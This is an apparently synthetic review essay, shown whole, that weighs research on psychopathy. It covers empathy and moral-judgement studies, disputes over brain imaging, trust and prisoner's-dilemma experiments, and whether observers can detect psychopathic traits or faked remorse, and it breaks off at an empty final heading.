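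*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* raises the related objection that the dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything. When the researchers asked people in the community about causing emotional distress, as distinct from physical harm, their judgments did vary with psychopathic traits.

Some evidence also goes against a neat split between knowing moral rules and caring about them. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable and asked others whether society would. If psychopathic people know the rules but do not care, their answers about society should look like everybody else's. The results suggested that both their own standards and their understanding of society's standards differed. So psychopathic people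 may know the rules a little less well than Cima and colleagues thought, though nothing in the pooled results suggests the moral blindness that Blair's patients seemed to show.

### Feelings that appear on request

Most experiments on emotion in psychopathy show people pictures or play them sounds, then record how they react. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (2018) points out that a weak reaction does not show that psychopathic people are unable to respond normally. They may be paying attention to something else, or they may have little motivation to respond.

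In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities by scanning the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and a control group. TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* describes the short films the participants watched, in which one hand touched another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. They first watched as they would watch a favourite film. In another part of the experiment, they tried to imagine what the person on screen was feeling. They also experienced the same kinds of touch themselves, so that the researchers could measure how far each person's brain response to real touch reappeared when that person was only watching.

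*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* reports that when psychopathic participants just watched painful touch, they showed little of the brain activity they had shown when touched themselves. When they tried to imagine the feeling, the overlap was similar to that of the control group. This is the pattern we would expect if they can empathise but don't do so by default. The review calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because it rests on brain activity alone. Similar activity in similar brain regions does not establish that the participants felt anything for the person on screen, let alone that they minded the person's pain.

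*The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* describes the recovery more cautiously, as a narrowing of the gap. It also reports a less encouraging experiment, in which people with PCL-R ratings looked at pictures of bodily harm and imagined it happening to themselves or to somebody else. When they imagined somebody else, those with higher interpersonal and affective scores had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula, two areas involved in emotion, despite the explicit instruction. Explicit instructions may therefore help with some tasks and not others, but Meffert and colleagues had only 18 psychopathic participants, too few to settle the question.

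Drayton and colleagues (2018) looked for a similar pattern in perspective-taking. Participants saw a cartoon figure in a room with dots on the walls and reported how many dots they themselves could see. Most people slow down when the figure can see a different number, even though its view is irrelevant, which suggests they take in its perspective without meaning to. Prisoners who were more psychopathic slowed down less, but they could still report the figure's view when asked. *Rational, emotional, or both?* groups this result with Meffert's as evidence that psychopathic people can process such information deliberately but tend not to do so spontaneously.

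According to the same review, people with psychopathic traits do as well as others when a task openly requires them to take someone's perspective. But in the 42 pooled studies mentioned earlier, they were worse at working out what others think or feel, so their deliberate perspective-taking may be slightly impaired too. In any case, counting dots a fraction of a second faster is very different from overlooking a business partner's interests.

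In a study of regret by Baskin-Sommers and colleagues (2016), participants chose between two wheels of fortune, then saw what the other wheel would have paid. People with more psychopathic traits reported at least as much regret as others when they had missed a better result, but when choosing, they did less to avoid options they might regret.

Regret over missed winnings is about oneself and guilt is about a wrong to someone else, so a person could easily feel plenty of one and none of the other. Still, the experiment shows why the timing of a feeling matters. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, guilt made players more cooperative because they counted it against defecting before they chose. A borrower who feels sorry only after spending the money gives the lender no protection.

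If the capacity is present but unused, that is another reason, besides Maibom's account, to expect a well-timed reminder to work better than a larger penalty. But these three experiments measured brain activity, reaction times and bets, and none tested whether participants would keep a promise.

### Sixty-six studies of empathy

All of this assumes that there is a deficit to explain. In *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (2025), Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Sonya McLaren, Stephanie Griffiths and Jarkko Jalava found little evidence of one. They collected 66 studies from 1980 to 2023, with 5,711 participants in all, that tested empathy in people rated on the PCL-R or a related checklist. Some studies used questionnaires or other empathy scales, while others asked people to identify emotions in pictures of faces or in videos. Only 182 of the 1,672 results (10.9%) were statistically significant.

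The reviewers counted results rather than averaging them because they did not think an average would be sensible. *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, Palo Alto University's digest of the review, quotes their reasons. More than a third of the studies gave incomplete statistics, and more than a fifth of the test results were unreported. To calculate an average, the reviewers would have had to omit or estimate around half of the results.

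Counting significant results can also mislead, because a test can miss significance either when there is no effect or when the sample is too small to detect one. The 66 studies averaged about 87 participants each. With 87 participants, a test will reach significance a little under half the time if the true correlation is 0.2, and only about 15% of the time if it is 0.1. A success rate of 10.9% is therefore hard to reconcile with a moderate deficit in every kind of empathy. It is compatible with a very small deficit, or with a larger one that only a few of the tests detected. It is also about twice the 5% expected by chance alone.

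If small samples were hiding a real deficit, however, the high-powered studies should have found it more often. Instead, 89.3% of their results were null, compared with 81.5% in the low-powered studies. This is the most damaging finding in the review, since it suggests that some of the positive results were flukes. Larsen and colleagues also suspect that researchers obtained many of the positive results by trying several analyses.

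Their case is weaker on the tests themselves. They acknowledge that many of the empathy scales have varying or unknown validity. And a test of recognising sad faces measures cognitive empathy. A good con artist presumably recognises a sad face easily, so a normal score is no evidence that he minds making people sad.

Researchers who average results from questionnaires and other tests tend to reach a different conclusion. Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, cite two meta-analyses from 2022 that found lower affective empathy and concern for others in psychopathy, and a smaller difference in cognitive empathy. Their own results were similar. They gave 804 men in American prisons two short questionnaires, one about taking other people's point of view and one about "empathic concern", or sympathy for people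 in trouble. They compared the 178 men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R with the 289 who scored 20 or less.

The high scorers reported less empathic concern and less perspective-taking. The difference in perspective-taking was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for empathic concern, but the difference in concern remained significant after they adjusted for perspective-taking. Low concern was also specifically related to Factor 1, the interpersonal and affective traits, when they held perspective-taking constant. The large sample makes this better evidence of a real difference than most single studies provide.

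The difference is still in what the men say about themselves. Faking does not easily explain it, because a prisoner who wanted to make a good impression would claim more sympathy, not less. A more serious problem is that a PCL-R rater also listens to the prisoner talk about himself. A man who sounds unsympathetic in the interview may describe himself the same way on the questionnaire, so the two measures could agree without either revealing what he feels. Radecki and colleagues say they might have learned more from a performance test.

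### The dispute over brain imaging

Brain scans seem to offer a way round this problem, and several theories link psychopathy to particular parts of the brain. Blair's theory emphasises the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps people register how good or bad an outcome is. Kiehl's theory covers a wider set of "paralimbic" regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex, which is involved in emotion and noticing errors. These theories draw partly on cases of patients with injuries in these areas. The most famous is Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who reportedly became impulsive and irresponsible after an accident. However, such patients rarely develop the full set of psychopathic traits.

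In *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (2024), Deming, Griffiths and colleagues reviewed 101 imaging studies of adults that examined these areas or the neighbouring dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. Of 1,573 tests, 85.4% found no significant relationship with psychopathy, and the significant results came from widely scattered locations. Two earlier meta-analyses had not agreed on whether the dorsomedial area was overactive or underactive in psychopathic people. Philip Deming and Michael Koenigs, who wrote one of those meta-analyses, were revising their own earlier work on this point.

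Higher-powered studies in this review found null results slightly less often, so a small real effect remains possible. The empathy review found the opposite pattern. The two reviews are not fully independent, since Larsen, Griffiths and Jalava worked on both. But Deming and colleagues registered their plan in advance and published their data, so anyone can check whether they counted fairly.

Larsen, in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, blames the review literature for the many accounts that call psychopathy a brain disorder. With Jalava, Griffiths and Emma Alcott, he catalogued 791 results from 38 studies of brain structure and found that 64.1% were null. They then looked at 45 reviews from the same period and found that, on average, only 9% of the reported results were null, and 19 reviews mentioned none. For the amygdala, under 3% of the results reported in the reviews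 were null, although a count published in 2022 had put the true figure at about 70%.

Larsen suspects "spin", the practice of making results look better than they are, but allows that some reviewers may have overlooked the null findings. Either way, the reviews would have misled any judge or parole board that relied on them. Larsen concludes that there is no reliable evidence of brain abnormalities of any kind, which is a stronger claim than the count supports. Although 64.1% of the results were null, the rest were significant, and that is far more than chance would produce. Larsen replies that many of the significant results point in opposite directions and that drug use, medication or head injuries might explain them.

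The prison study by Radecki and colleagues tests both positions and does not fully support either. Men with high PCL-R scores had a larger cortical surface area than men with low scores, both overall and in 65 of the 360 regions the researchers examined. Adjusting for race and years of drug use made little difference. In men whose data the researchers had held back, surface area predicted about 8% of the variation in Factor 1 scores, which is modest but hard to dismiss.

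Yet Radecki and colleagues had expected the opposite, because an earlier meta-analysis of 519 participants had found less grey matter in psychopathy, and the amount of grey matter usually rises and falls with surface area. The larger study reversed the standard finding, so Larsen's complaint about inconsistency looks justified, and another large sample is needed to show which result holds.

The scans showed even less about missing feelings. Neither surface area nor cortical thickness was related to the men's scores for empathic concern or perspective-taking. The regions with extra surface area overlapped with areas that other studies have linked to social emotion and pain, but many mental activities use those areas, and a larger surface doesn't obviously indicate weaker emotion. Even if every brain difference in the study is real, those differences don't show whether the men with high psychopathy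 scores feel guilty when they let someone down.

### Larsen's case against the diagnosis

In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Larsen argues that courts and prisons should stop using psychopathy assessments. He describes the book as part scientific criticism and part activism. He reviews research from 1980 to 2024 and rejects all the main claims about psychopathic people, including that they are unusually dangerous and that treatment does not help them. Larsen calls psychopathy a "zombie idea", by which he means that it keeps attracting new researchers although the evidence has already refuted it. He says nobody has ever documented a person who fits the whole description, and he suspects no such person exists.

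His claim that a person can seem to lack empathy without lacking it is well supported. The empathy review notes that clinicians find lack of remorse and lack of empathy difficult to score reliably. The University of Toronto's earlier profile of Larsen, *Outdated understanding of psychopathy impairs treatment, contributes to stigma*, mentions evidence that a person's PCL-R score depends on whether the prosecution or the defence hired the psychologist. Radecki and colleagues' raters agreed closely, but they had trained under the same supervisor, and two raters who agree can both be wrong about what a man feels.

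Because the traits vary by degree, though, looking for someone who fits every part of the description is a severe test. The failure to find such a person counts against the popular image of someone with no conscience, but it does not show that prisoners with high scores feel as much for other people as prisoners with low scores do. The larger samples suggest that high scorers feel, or at least report, somewhat less. Researchers can still use this difference to study whether people with less concern for others break more agreements, but they cannot learn from it how someone with no concern at all would behave.

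## Economic games: do people high in psychopathic traits return trust?

Economic games test whether people will give something up for another person, which none of the laboratory tests described so far did. A trustee who splits the money loses cash that he could have kept. Researchers can also change the incentives. If people high in psychopathic traits betray trust more than others only when nobody can punish them, then incentives can substitute for guilt. If they still betray trust more when somebody can punish them, incentives replace guilt only in part.

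### One meeting and no penalty

Ibáñez, Sabater-Grande and colleagues (2016), in *Take the Money and Run*, paid 220 students in Spain to play the trust game once with an anonymous partner. The rules were the same as in the Greek prison experiment, except that a trustee who kept the money got €30 instead of €35. Of the 110 trusters, 52 chose to trust their partner. Of those partners, 33 split the money and 19 kept it.

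The 19 students who kept the money scored higher on both the primary and the secondary items of the Levenson questionnaire. The researchers also combined all their personality scales into four broad factors. The factor that best predicted keeping the money consisted mainly of primary psychopathy and disagreeableness, and a student one standard deviation higher on it had roughly a third of the odds of splitting. Students who did better on a reasoning test were more likely to split, so keeping the money was not simply a result of better reasoning. Psychopathy scores did not predict whether trusters were willing to trust, but warm, outgoing students trusted more.

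Balafoutas and colleagues found similar results among prisoners. Of their 176 inmates, 105 played the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, and about two-thirds of the trustees split the money. Those who kept it averaged 41 on the primary items, which run from 16 to 64, while those who split it averaged 33. On the secondary items the averages were 24 and 22, too close to show a clear difference. The researchers attribute this result to secondary traits in their discussion, but in their own figures it is linked to primary traits. Again, scores were unrelated to giving trust.

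The prison result comes from only 39 men with usable primary scores. Its p-value implies a large difference, about 0.8 standard deviations, but in a sample this small the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.5. The result is more credible because students and prisoners, tested in different countries, showed effects in the same direction.

Trustees split the money often enough that trusting a stranger still paid, with an expected payoff of about €14.50 among the students and €14.80 among the prisoners, compared with €10 for refusing.

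In the prison dilemma, 55% of the men cooperated, and those who defected had higher primary and secondary scores. The remaining 71 inmates played a corruption game. Two "firms" bid for a public project, each dividing 10 points between the quality of the work and a bribe, and an "official" picked the winner. Quality benefited all three players, but the official earned most by taking the bigger bribe. The 11 of 23 officials who took the bigger bribe scored higher on both kinds of trait than the rest. Among the men playing firms, however, those who offered large bribes scored no higher than those who offered small ones. A firm may offer a bribe only because it expects its rival to, while an official who takes one chooses to gain at the other players' expense.

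In a further task at the prison, inmates chose between equal and unequal payments to themselves and another man. Those whose choices the researchers classed as spiteful, meaning that they would give up money to leave the other man worse off, had higher secondary scores. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to manage psychopathic people with incentives, because a penalty may do little to deter someone who will accept a loss to harm another person.

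Other research makes it unlikely that the basic result is a fluke. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which psychopathy was among the personality traits most strongly linked to less prosocial behaviour. Preregistered tests, in which researchers commit to their analysis before seeing the data, are harder to find. Hepp, Mohr and Niedtfeld (2022) preregistered theirs in *Maladaptive personality traits as predictors of prosocial and trusting behavior*, but they studied antagonism rather than psychopathy. They also measured prosocial behaviour with a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. This game doesn't test whether people return trust, because the other player hasn't trusted the divider with anything.

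### Is it guilt that is missing?

A trustee might keep the money because he does not realise what his partner expects, or because he realises and does not mind. Gong, Brazil and colleagues (2019), in *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness*, tried to distinguish these explanations. Sixty-three participants at a Dutch university, 50 of them women, played 30 rounds as trustee, with a new partner each round. The partner could send up to €10, which the experimenters quadrupled. Before deciding how much to send back, the trustee guessed how much the partner was hoping for. Afterwards, trustees rated how guilty they would have felt if they had returned less.

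The researchers fitted each person's choices to a formula:

U = (1 − θ)M − θ × max(E − S, 0)

Here M is the money the trustee keeps, S is the amount returned, E is the amount the trustee thinks the partner expects, and θ is sensitivity to guilt, between 0 and 1. Until S reaches E, each extra euro returned lowers the trustee's utility by 1 − θ through lost money and raises it by θ through reduced guilt. So the trustee returns E if θ is above one-half and nothing if it is below. Real people do not switch so sharply, so a second parameter allows for erratic choices.

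Participants who scored higher on the PPI questionnaire made about the same guesses as other participants about how much their partners expected. But they anticipated less guilt (a correlation of −0.33) and had a lower θ (−0.28). Gong and colleagues concluded that high scorers understand what others expect but give it less weight.

That conclusion fits the evidence on moral judgement in the last section, but it goes a little beyond the data. The study compared the average size of the guesses, and a person could get the average right while misjudging each partner. The θ figures come from the same choices they are meant to explain, so they can't distinguish a greedy trustee from a guiltless one. The guilt ratings are independent of the choices, but they are self-reports. The amount people returned was related to only one part of the questionnaire, fearless dominance, which has more to do with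 boldness than with conscience. Scores on a second questionnaire, based on the PCL-R, were unrelated to anything in the game.

### Playing the same partner again

In theory, differences in guilt should matter less when players expect to meet again, but experiments on repeated play have given conflicting results.

Mokros and colleagues (2008) are usually cited for the view that repetition does not help. As Balbuena and colleagues describe the experiment, 24 psychopathic patients and 24 men from the general population played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer. The patients defected more and won more. But the computer was playing "tit-for-two-tats", which retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a player who defects every other round is never punished. With the Greek prison payoffs, that player would average 8 points a round, against 7 for steady cooperation. The patients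 may have been exploiting a lenient opponent, as any alert selfish player would, and we can infer little from the result about how they would treat a partner who retaliated after a single defection.

James Rilling and colleagues (2007) studied 30 people with no clinical diagnosis. According to Balafoutas and colleagues, men in that study who scored higher on the Levenson questionnaire cooperated less in repeated play, but scores on another questionnaire, the PPI, made no difference. Whether psychopathic traits were linked to less cooperation therefore depended on the questionnaire used.

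Rosenberger, Pfabigan and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness norm violations in anti-social psychopathic offenders in a repeated trust game*, used the PCL-R to measure psychopathy. They compared 25 violent offenders in an Austrian prison with 23 other men of similar age, education and intelligence. Each man played 20 rounds as trustee with what he believed was the same human investor. The investor was actually a program that invested more or less roughly according to how well he had treated it. Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial traits, predicted unfair returns. Offenders in the upper half on Factor 2 made fair returns in 7.5% of rounds, compared with about 19% for those in the lower half. Factor 1, the interpersonal and affective traits, did not predict unfair returns, although the researchers had expected it to.

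A return counted as "fair" only if both players ended the round with exactly the same amount. The investor started with 20 units and the experimenters tripled whatever he sent, so if he sent 12, the only fair return was 14. Even non-offenders returned the fair amount in only 22% of rounds. An impulsive man who did not bother with the arithmetic would count as unfair, and the offenders' most common choice was to return more than the fair amount. Rosenberger and colleagues suspect that this generosity was manipulative, but they acknowledge that they could not test this. Offenders and non-offenders each earned roughly €7, and neither PCL-R factor predicted earnings.

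The comparison also left out two non-offenders who had returned nothing, because their choices did not vary enough to analyse. Excluding these two, the most selfish men in their group, makes the offenders look worse. However, 25 offenders are too few to rule out a role for Factor 1. With that few, a simple correlation of 0.4 would fail to reach significance about half the time.

Balbuena and colleagues built their simulation from the newest of these experiments. Sixty male students, chosen from the top and bottom quarters on the Levenson scale, each played 40 rounds with one partner. High scorers did not defect significantly more often than low scorers. They defected without provocation in 42% of possible rounds, compared with 45% for low scorers, but retaliated after 78% of defections, compared with 68%. The difference in retaliation is less certain than it looks, because the test treated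 every round as independent although each man played 40. The men also played for very little money, winning about 74 cents on average at a cent a point.

### Faces, groups and what the questionnaires pick up

If psychopathic people can empathize but seldom do, showing them how the other player feels might make them cooperate. Testori, Harris and colleagues (2019) tested this with 192 people online in *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. After each of 30 rounds, participants saw a short video of the supposed other player. Depending on the version, the face smiled when they cooperated, looked sad when they defected, did both or stayed neutral. The faces made no difference to cooperation, and there was no clear sign that they affected people high and low in psychopathy differently. People higher in fearless dominance cooperated slightly less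 (a correlation of −0.17).

This is weak evidence against the idea, because participants received a flat £2 however they played, half knew they were playing a computer, and many may have guessed that the faces were fake. But an earlier experiment that Ibáñez and colleagues describe did not support the idea either. Emotional feedback went with more cooperation among people low in psychopathic traits, but high scorers still cooperated poorly.

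Psychopathic players might also affect how everyone else behaves. In *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks* by Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth (2019), 190 students played in virtual rings of 5 to 11 people. In each of 50 rounds, a player could give up 20 points so that each neighbour gained 60, or do nothing. The researchers classed the top quarter of scorers on psychopathic traits as "high" and formed groups in which none, about 20% or about half of the players were high scorers.

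In groups where half the players were high scorers, the odds of a cooperative choice were about 60% lower than in groups with none. When 20% were high scorers, the overall difference was not significant, though cooperation dipped in the third quarter of the game. A player's own score did not predict cooperation once the researchers accounted for the group, so the low scorers in mixed groups may have become less cooperative too.

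That would be an important finding for anyone running a team, but it needs to be replicated. There were only 23 groups, and the analysis treated the players in a ring as independent even though they were constantly reacting to one another. The "high" scorers were high only relative to a student sample that scored well below the general public. The results for pairs in Balbuena and colleagues' experiment also point the other way, since pairs of one high and one low scorer defected less than pairs of two low scorers.

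The choice of measure explains a good deal of this disagreement. Levenson primary scores, fearless dominance and PCL-R Factor 2 all sometimes predict less cooperative play, but only the Levenson primary items measure something much like a lack of concern for others. Those items are close to direct questions about how a person would play, and they predict play best in anonymous one-shot games, where concern for others is the main reason to be honest.

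### Do penalties close the gap?

Comparing separate studies cannot settle this, because the participants, questionnaires and payoffs all differ at once. Testing the same people in both situations is better.

In the dictator game, one player decides how to split some money. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the split, and then nobody gets anything. Summarising earlier work, Rosenberger and colleagues report that psychopathic offenders keep most of the money as dictators but make offers as fair as other people's when the recipient can reject them. This is what we would expect if incentives stood in for guilt. However, *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits* (2017) notes that one of those studies had only six men with primary psychopathy. Among its own participants, who came from the general population, those with more primary psychopathic traits offered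 a stranger less in both games. But the money was imaginary, so they lost nothing if an offer was rejected. *Mediating role of attenuated physiological arousal* (2019) also found that people with more primary traits chose unfair options more often, whether or not the partner could take revenge.

*On the psychology and economics of antisocial personality* (Engelmann, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest support for penalties. People with more antisocial personalities honoured trust significantly less when their partner could not punish them. According to a summary from the University of Amsterdam (2019), they adjusted their behaviour when sanctions were possible and earned significantly more than others overall. They also punished betrayal harshly, apparently because they assumed most people were as antisocial as they were. Antisocial personality is broader than psychopathy,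 so some of these people may have felt plenty of guilt.

The prospect of meeting again can have a similar effect. Scheeff, Jusyte and Schönenberg (2018), in *Investigating social-contextual determinants of cooperation in incarcerated violent offenders*, gave 52 violent offenders and 46 other men 10 units at a time to keep or share, and doubled whatever they shared. The men met some partners once and others twice. At the second meeting, the partner gave back as many units as the participant had given at the first. Each unit a man shared at the first meeting therefore brought him two at the second, so a purely selfish man who had noticed the pattern would give all 10 units at the first meeting and none at the second.

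The participants moved only partway in that direction. On average they gave 4.0 units to partners they would meet once, 5.4 at the first of two meetings and 3.6 at the second. The offenders responded to the prospect of a second meeting about as much as the other men did. They gave less overall (4.3 units against 5.1), and this difference did not shrink significantly when a second meeting was coming.

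Among the offenders, the prospect of meeting again may have mattered more to men with higher psychopathy scores. Total scores correlated at −0.26 with giving in single meetings and −0.05 in repeated ones, but none of these correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The callousness items had almost no relation to giving in either situation, so if the pattern is real, it probably reflects a criminal and erratic way of life more than a lack of guilt.

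In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (2013), students talked with a stranger and then played a single prisoner's dilemma. Those with more primary psychopathic traits were less likely to cooperate with someone who had interrupted them a lot, or with whom they had found nothing in common. The researchers interpreted this as selective defection against people who seemed unlikely to be useful later.

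In these experiments, people high in psychopathic traits responded to penalties and to the prospect of future dealings, in some studies as much as anyone else. It is less clear whether this is enough to make them as trustworthy as others, because the studies in which the gap between the two groups disappeared were small, and those in which it persisted mostly used questionnaires or imaginary money.

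The games also leave out two conditions that matter outside the laboratory. In none of the repeated games could a cheated player warn the cheat's next partner, so they don't test Mealey's idea that reputation keeps cheats in check. Players also retaliate within seconds or minutes, so the games don't show how an impatient person would respond to a penalty that is months away. Someone who behaves well for 20 rounds because retaliation would come in the next round may still default on a loan.

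## Detection studies: can others recognise psychopathic traits?

Most players in these games never met their partners, but lenders and employers usually meet people before relying on them. If they could tell who lacked guilt, they could turn those people away or watch them more closely. Popular accounts of detection tend to treat three questions as one: whether psychopathic traits show in a person's manner, whether the person can fake the feelings that would hide them, and whether observers act on what they notice. A trait could be obvious to anyone told to look for it but still go unnoticed in a job interview.

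### A few seconds of video

Fowler, Lilienfeld and Patrick (2009), in *Detecting psychopathy from thin slices of behavior*, took short clips from videotaped PCL-R interviews with 96 male prisoners. Nearly all the clips lasted 5, 10 or 20 seconds, with sound only, picture only or both. They left out anything about crime, so the men were mostly talking about family, friends, work or school. Forty students read brief descriptions of psychopathy and of each of its two factors, then rated from 1 to 7 how well each man fitted these descriptions.

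The students did better than chance. Ten Brinke, Porter and colleagues (2017) reanalysed 88 of the clips in *An Examination of the Communication Styles Associated with Psychopathy* and reported that the ratings correlated with PCL-R scores at 0.35 for Factor 1, 0.26 for Factor 2 and 0.23 for the total. The students detected interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulativeness, most accurately.

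These correlations overstate how accurate a single observer would be, because they use the average of 40 students' ratings, in which one student's errors cancel out another's. Judging by how closely the students agreed, a single student's ratings would have had correlations of about 0.22 for Factor 1 and 0.13 for the total. At 0.13, a man whom the student placed in the top half for psychopathy would actually be there about 54% of the time.

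The PCL-R scores also came from the same interviews as the clips. A trained rater would have given a man points for being smooth and self-important, and the students may have noticed the same smoothness. That would be impressive after only five seconds, but it wouldn't show that they could tell he felt no guilt.

The students were more accurate with 5- and 10-second clips than with longer ones. Ten Brinke and colleagues mention the possibility that people have an intuitive "predator radar", which a psychopathic person's charm soon disrupts. The finding is provisional, as they say, because each clip showed a different man and only about 30 men appeared at each length.

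Their own analysis looked for the cues the students had used. Men with higher Factor 1 scores gestured more, used more angry words and were more likely to smile in a way that creased the skin around the eyes. The students relied on all three cues. They also gave higher ratings to men who seldom said "um", although this was unrelated to the men's actual scores. The result for smiles is shaky, because only 8 of the 50 clips with a clear view of the face showed this kind of smile.

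Kent Kiehl's team used software to track prisoners' head movements during interviews and found that men with more psychopathic traits kept their heads stiller. According to PsyPost's *The psychopathic stare* (2021), this was mainly true of men with severe, varied and persistent antisocial behaviour, so stillness may be a better sign of such behaviour than of callousness.

### Women, students and photographs

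The results are weaker outside male prisons. In *Individual differences and rating errors in first impressions of psychopathy* (Gillen, Bergstrom and Forth, 2016), 67 students judged 22 female offenders from similarly brief material. The students' ratings were not significantly accurate, though with so few women the researchers could easily have missed a correlation like the one for men.

For *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices*, Manson, Gervais and Bryant (2018) filmed 105 students in Los Angeles chatting in groups of three strangers, then played the first 90 seconds to 108 other students. Some judges heard the conversation, some saw silent video and some heard speech so muffled that they could follow only its rhythm and pitch. The judges filled in the Levenson questionnaire for each speaker, and the researchers compared their answers with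 the speaker's own.

Judges who could hear the words could detect primary psychopathy, but only slightly. Speakers whose self-reported scores were one standard deviation higher received ratings about a tenth of a standard deviation higher. White speakers received ratings almost a quarter of a standard deviation higher than other speakers, although their self-reported scores did not differ significantly. After the researchers controlled for ethnicity, the link between ratings and self-reports was no longer significant. More empathetic judges did no better than others, and did worse when the video was silent.

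Photographs give observers even less information. In *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces*, Olderbak, Bader and colleagues (2021) showed American adults pictures of 30 men, including prisoners and nurses, whom interviewers had rated on a short version of the checklist. In a second study, Australian students saw 12 men from the same pool, each with seven expressions. In both studies, the typical observer's ratings correlated with the interviewers' at only about 0.1. Correlations for individual Australians ranged from −0.68 to 0.76, but with 12 faces much of that spread is chance.

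The observers agreed with one another to some extent, largely because of a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every specific judgement. In the Australian study, differences between the men accounted for 20% of the variation in ratings of manipulativeness. That fell to 3% when the researchers controlled for ratings of other traits, such as attractiveness and trustworthiness. Controlling for trustworthiness may be too strict, since looking untrustworthy is close to looking manipulative. Even so, Olderbak and colleagues advise scepticism about any "gut" feeling based on a picture or a short clip, and their correlations support that advice.

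### Faking fear and remorse

In Mealey's theory, cheats gain by faking the emotions that make other people look trustworthy. In 2015 the psychologist Angela Book and her colleagues tested whether psychopathic people are good at this.

In the first experiment, 31 prisoners, 50 men from the surrounding town and 40 students looked at a photograph of a frightened face and copied it. Other students, who knew the expression was meant to be fear, rated how genuine each attempt looked. Men who scored higher on Levenson's primary psychopathy items made more convincing faces, with correlations of 0.32 among the prisoners and townsmen and 0.35 among the students. The prisoners' PCL-R Factor 1 scores had a correlation of 0.23 with the ratings, which was not significant. Copying a photograph that stays in view mostly tests control of the face, so a good amateur actor with an ordinary conscience would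 presumably do well at it.

The second experiment was closer to what a parole board or a wronged partner has to judge. Forty-five male students told true stories about things they had done and pretended to be sorry, with lottery tickets as a reward for success. Total psychopathy scores were unrelated to how sincere they seemed (a correlation of −0.01). Factor 1 scores predicted seeming sincere, at 0.42, only after the researchers held impulsive and self-centred traits constant. Without that adjustment, the correlation was 0.14 and not significant. The questionnaire was a short form of the PPI, whose first factor is fearless dominance, so the students who faked remorse well may have been bold rather than lacking in guilt.

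Four violent offenders did the same in the third experiment, and 70 students found the two with high Factor 1 scores more genuine than the two with low scores. Seventy raters are enough to establish that those two men were better actors than the other two, but four offenders are too few to establish that the difference had anything to do with psychopathy.

Brock University quoted Book as saying that psychopaths can look "more genuine than other people". The experiments do not show this, because nobody in them expressed real remorse for comparison. Porter and colleagues (2011), as summarised by ten Brinke and colleagues, provide better evidence on faking in general. In that work, people with more psychopathic traits, particularly Factor 1 traits, showed fewer signs of their real reaction when they faked an expression that didn't match the picture they were viewing. One explanation is that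 they had a weaker reaction to hide.

Psychopathic people's spontaneous expressions may be less convincing. Most people's faces react slightly and automatically to a smile or a scowl, and PsyPost's *Pulling off the mask of sanity* describes a study in which psychopathic patients' faces did this less. As in the brain scans of people watching painful touch, the patients' response was weak by default, but they might well manage it on purpose.

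### Lying well and lying often

Someone who often deceives people may be a skilled liar or may just lie a lot. Skill is hard to demonstrate, partly because people are generally bad at detecting lies. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* cites a meta-analysis of 247 samples in which people correctly distinguished lies from truth 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, tested lying face to face. Seventy-five adults sat in groups of five and took turns describing their opinion on a public issue, truthfully or falsely, while the others judged whether to believe them. The best performers could win £50. Listeners were right 51.5% of the time. Speakers with more psychopathic traits were no harder to catch (a correlation of −0.06) and no more believable overall. Those who thought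 lying more acceptable lied slightly more successfully. A sample of 75 can't rule out a small advantage for psychopathic speakers, but the results make the master manipulator of popular books seem unlikely, at least among ordinary adults.

Andreea Turi and colleagues ran the same game in a Romanian maximum-security prison. Dolan (2025) reports in *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* that prisoners who had trouble describing their own feelings told less convincing lies, and that prisoners with higher psychopathy scores were worse at spotting other people's lies. Neither result fits the idea that emotional shallowness makes a person a better con artist.

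The evidence that psychopathic people lie more often is stronger. Verschuere and in 't Hout (2016), in *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature*, gave 50 violent offenders simple questions, such as whether it was 2014. A cue before each question told them to lie, to tell the truth or to choose. They took about a tenth of a second longer to lie than to tell the truth, and made errors on 32% of trials when lying, compared with 18% when telling the truth. Psychopathic traits made no reliable difference to the delay or the extra errors.

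When the men could choose whether to lie, those in the top third for grandiose and manipulative traits lied 31% of the time, and those in the bottom third lied 10% of the time. Lying was likely to lose them money, because the researchers deducted money for slow or wrong answers, and the researchers suggest that the men with high scores lied compulsively. But the men who lied most also lost the least speed and accuracy when they lied, so lying may have been easier for them. The trait scale also asks directly about lying and conning people, so the finding partly shows that men who say they lie do lie. Callous and unemotional traits, which are closer to a lack of guilt, were not significantly related to how often the men lied.

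Frequent liars get more practice. Inverse's *Psychopaths Aren't Better At Lying, Just Better at Learning How* describes an experiment in which people with psychopathic tendencies quickly got better at lying after a couple of training sessions, while others barely improved. If that result holds up, the skill could grow with experience, though the offenders in the Dutch study presumably had plenty of experience and still found lying harder than telling the truth.

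### Whether observers act on what they see

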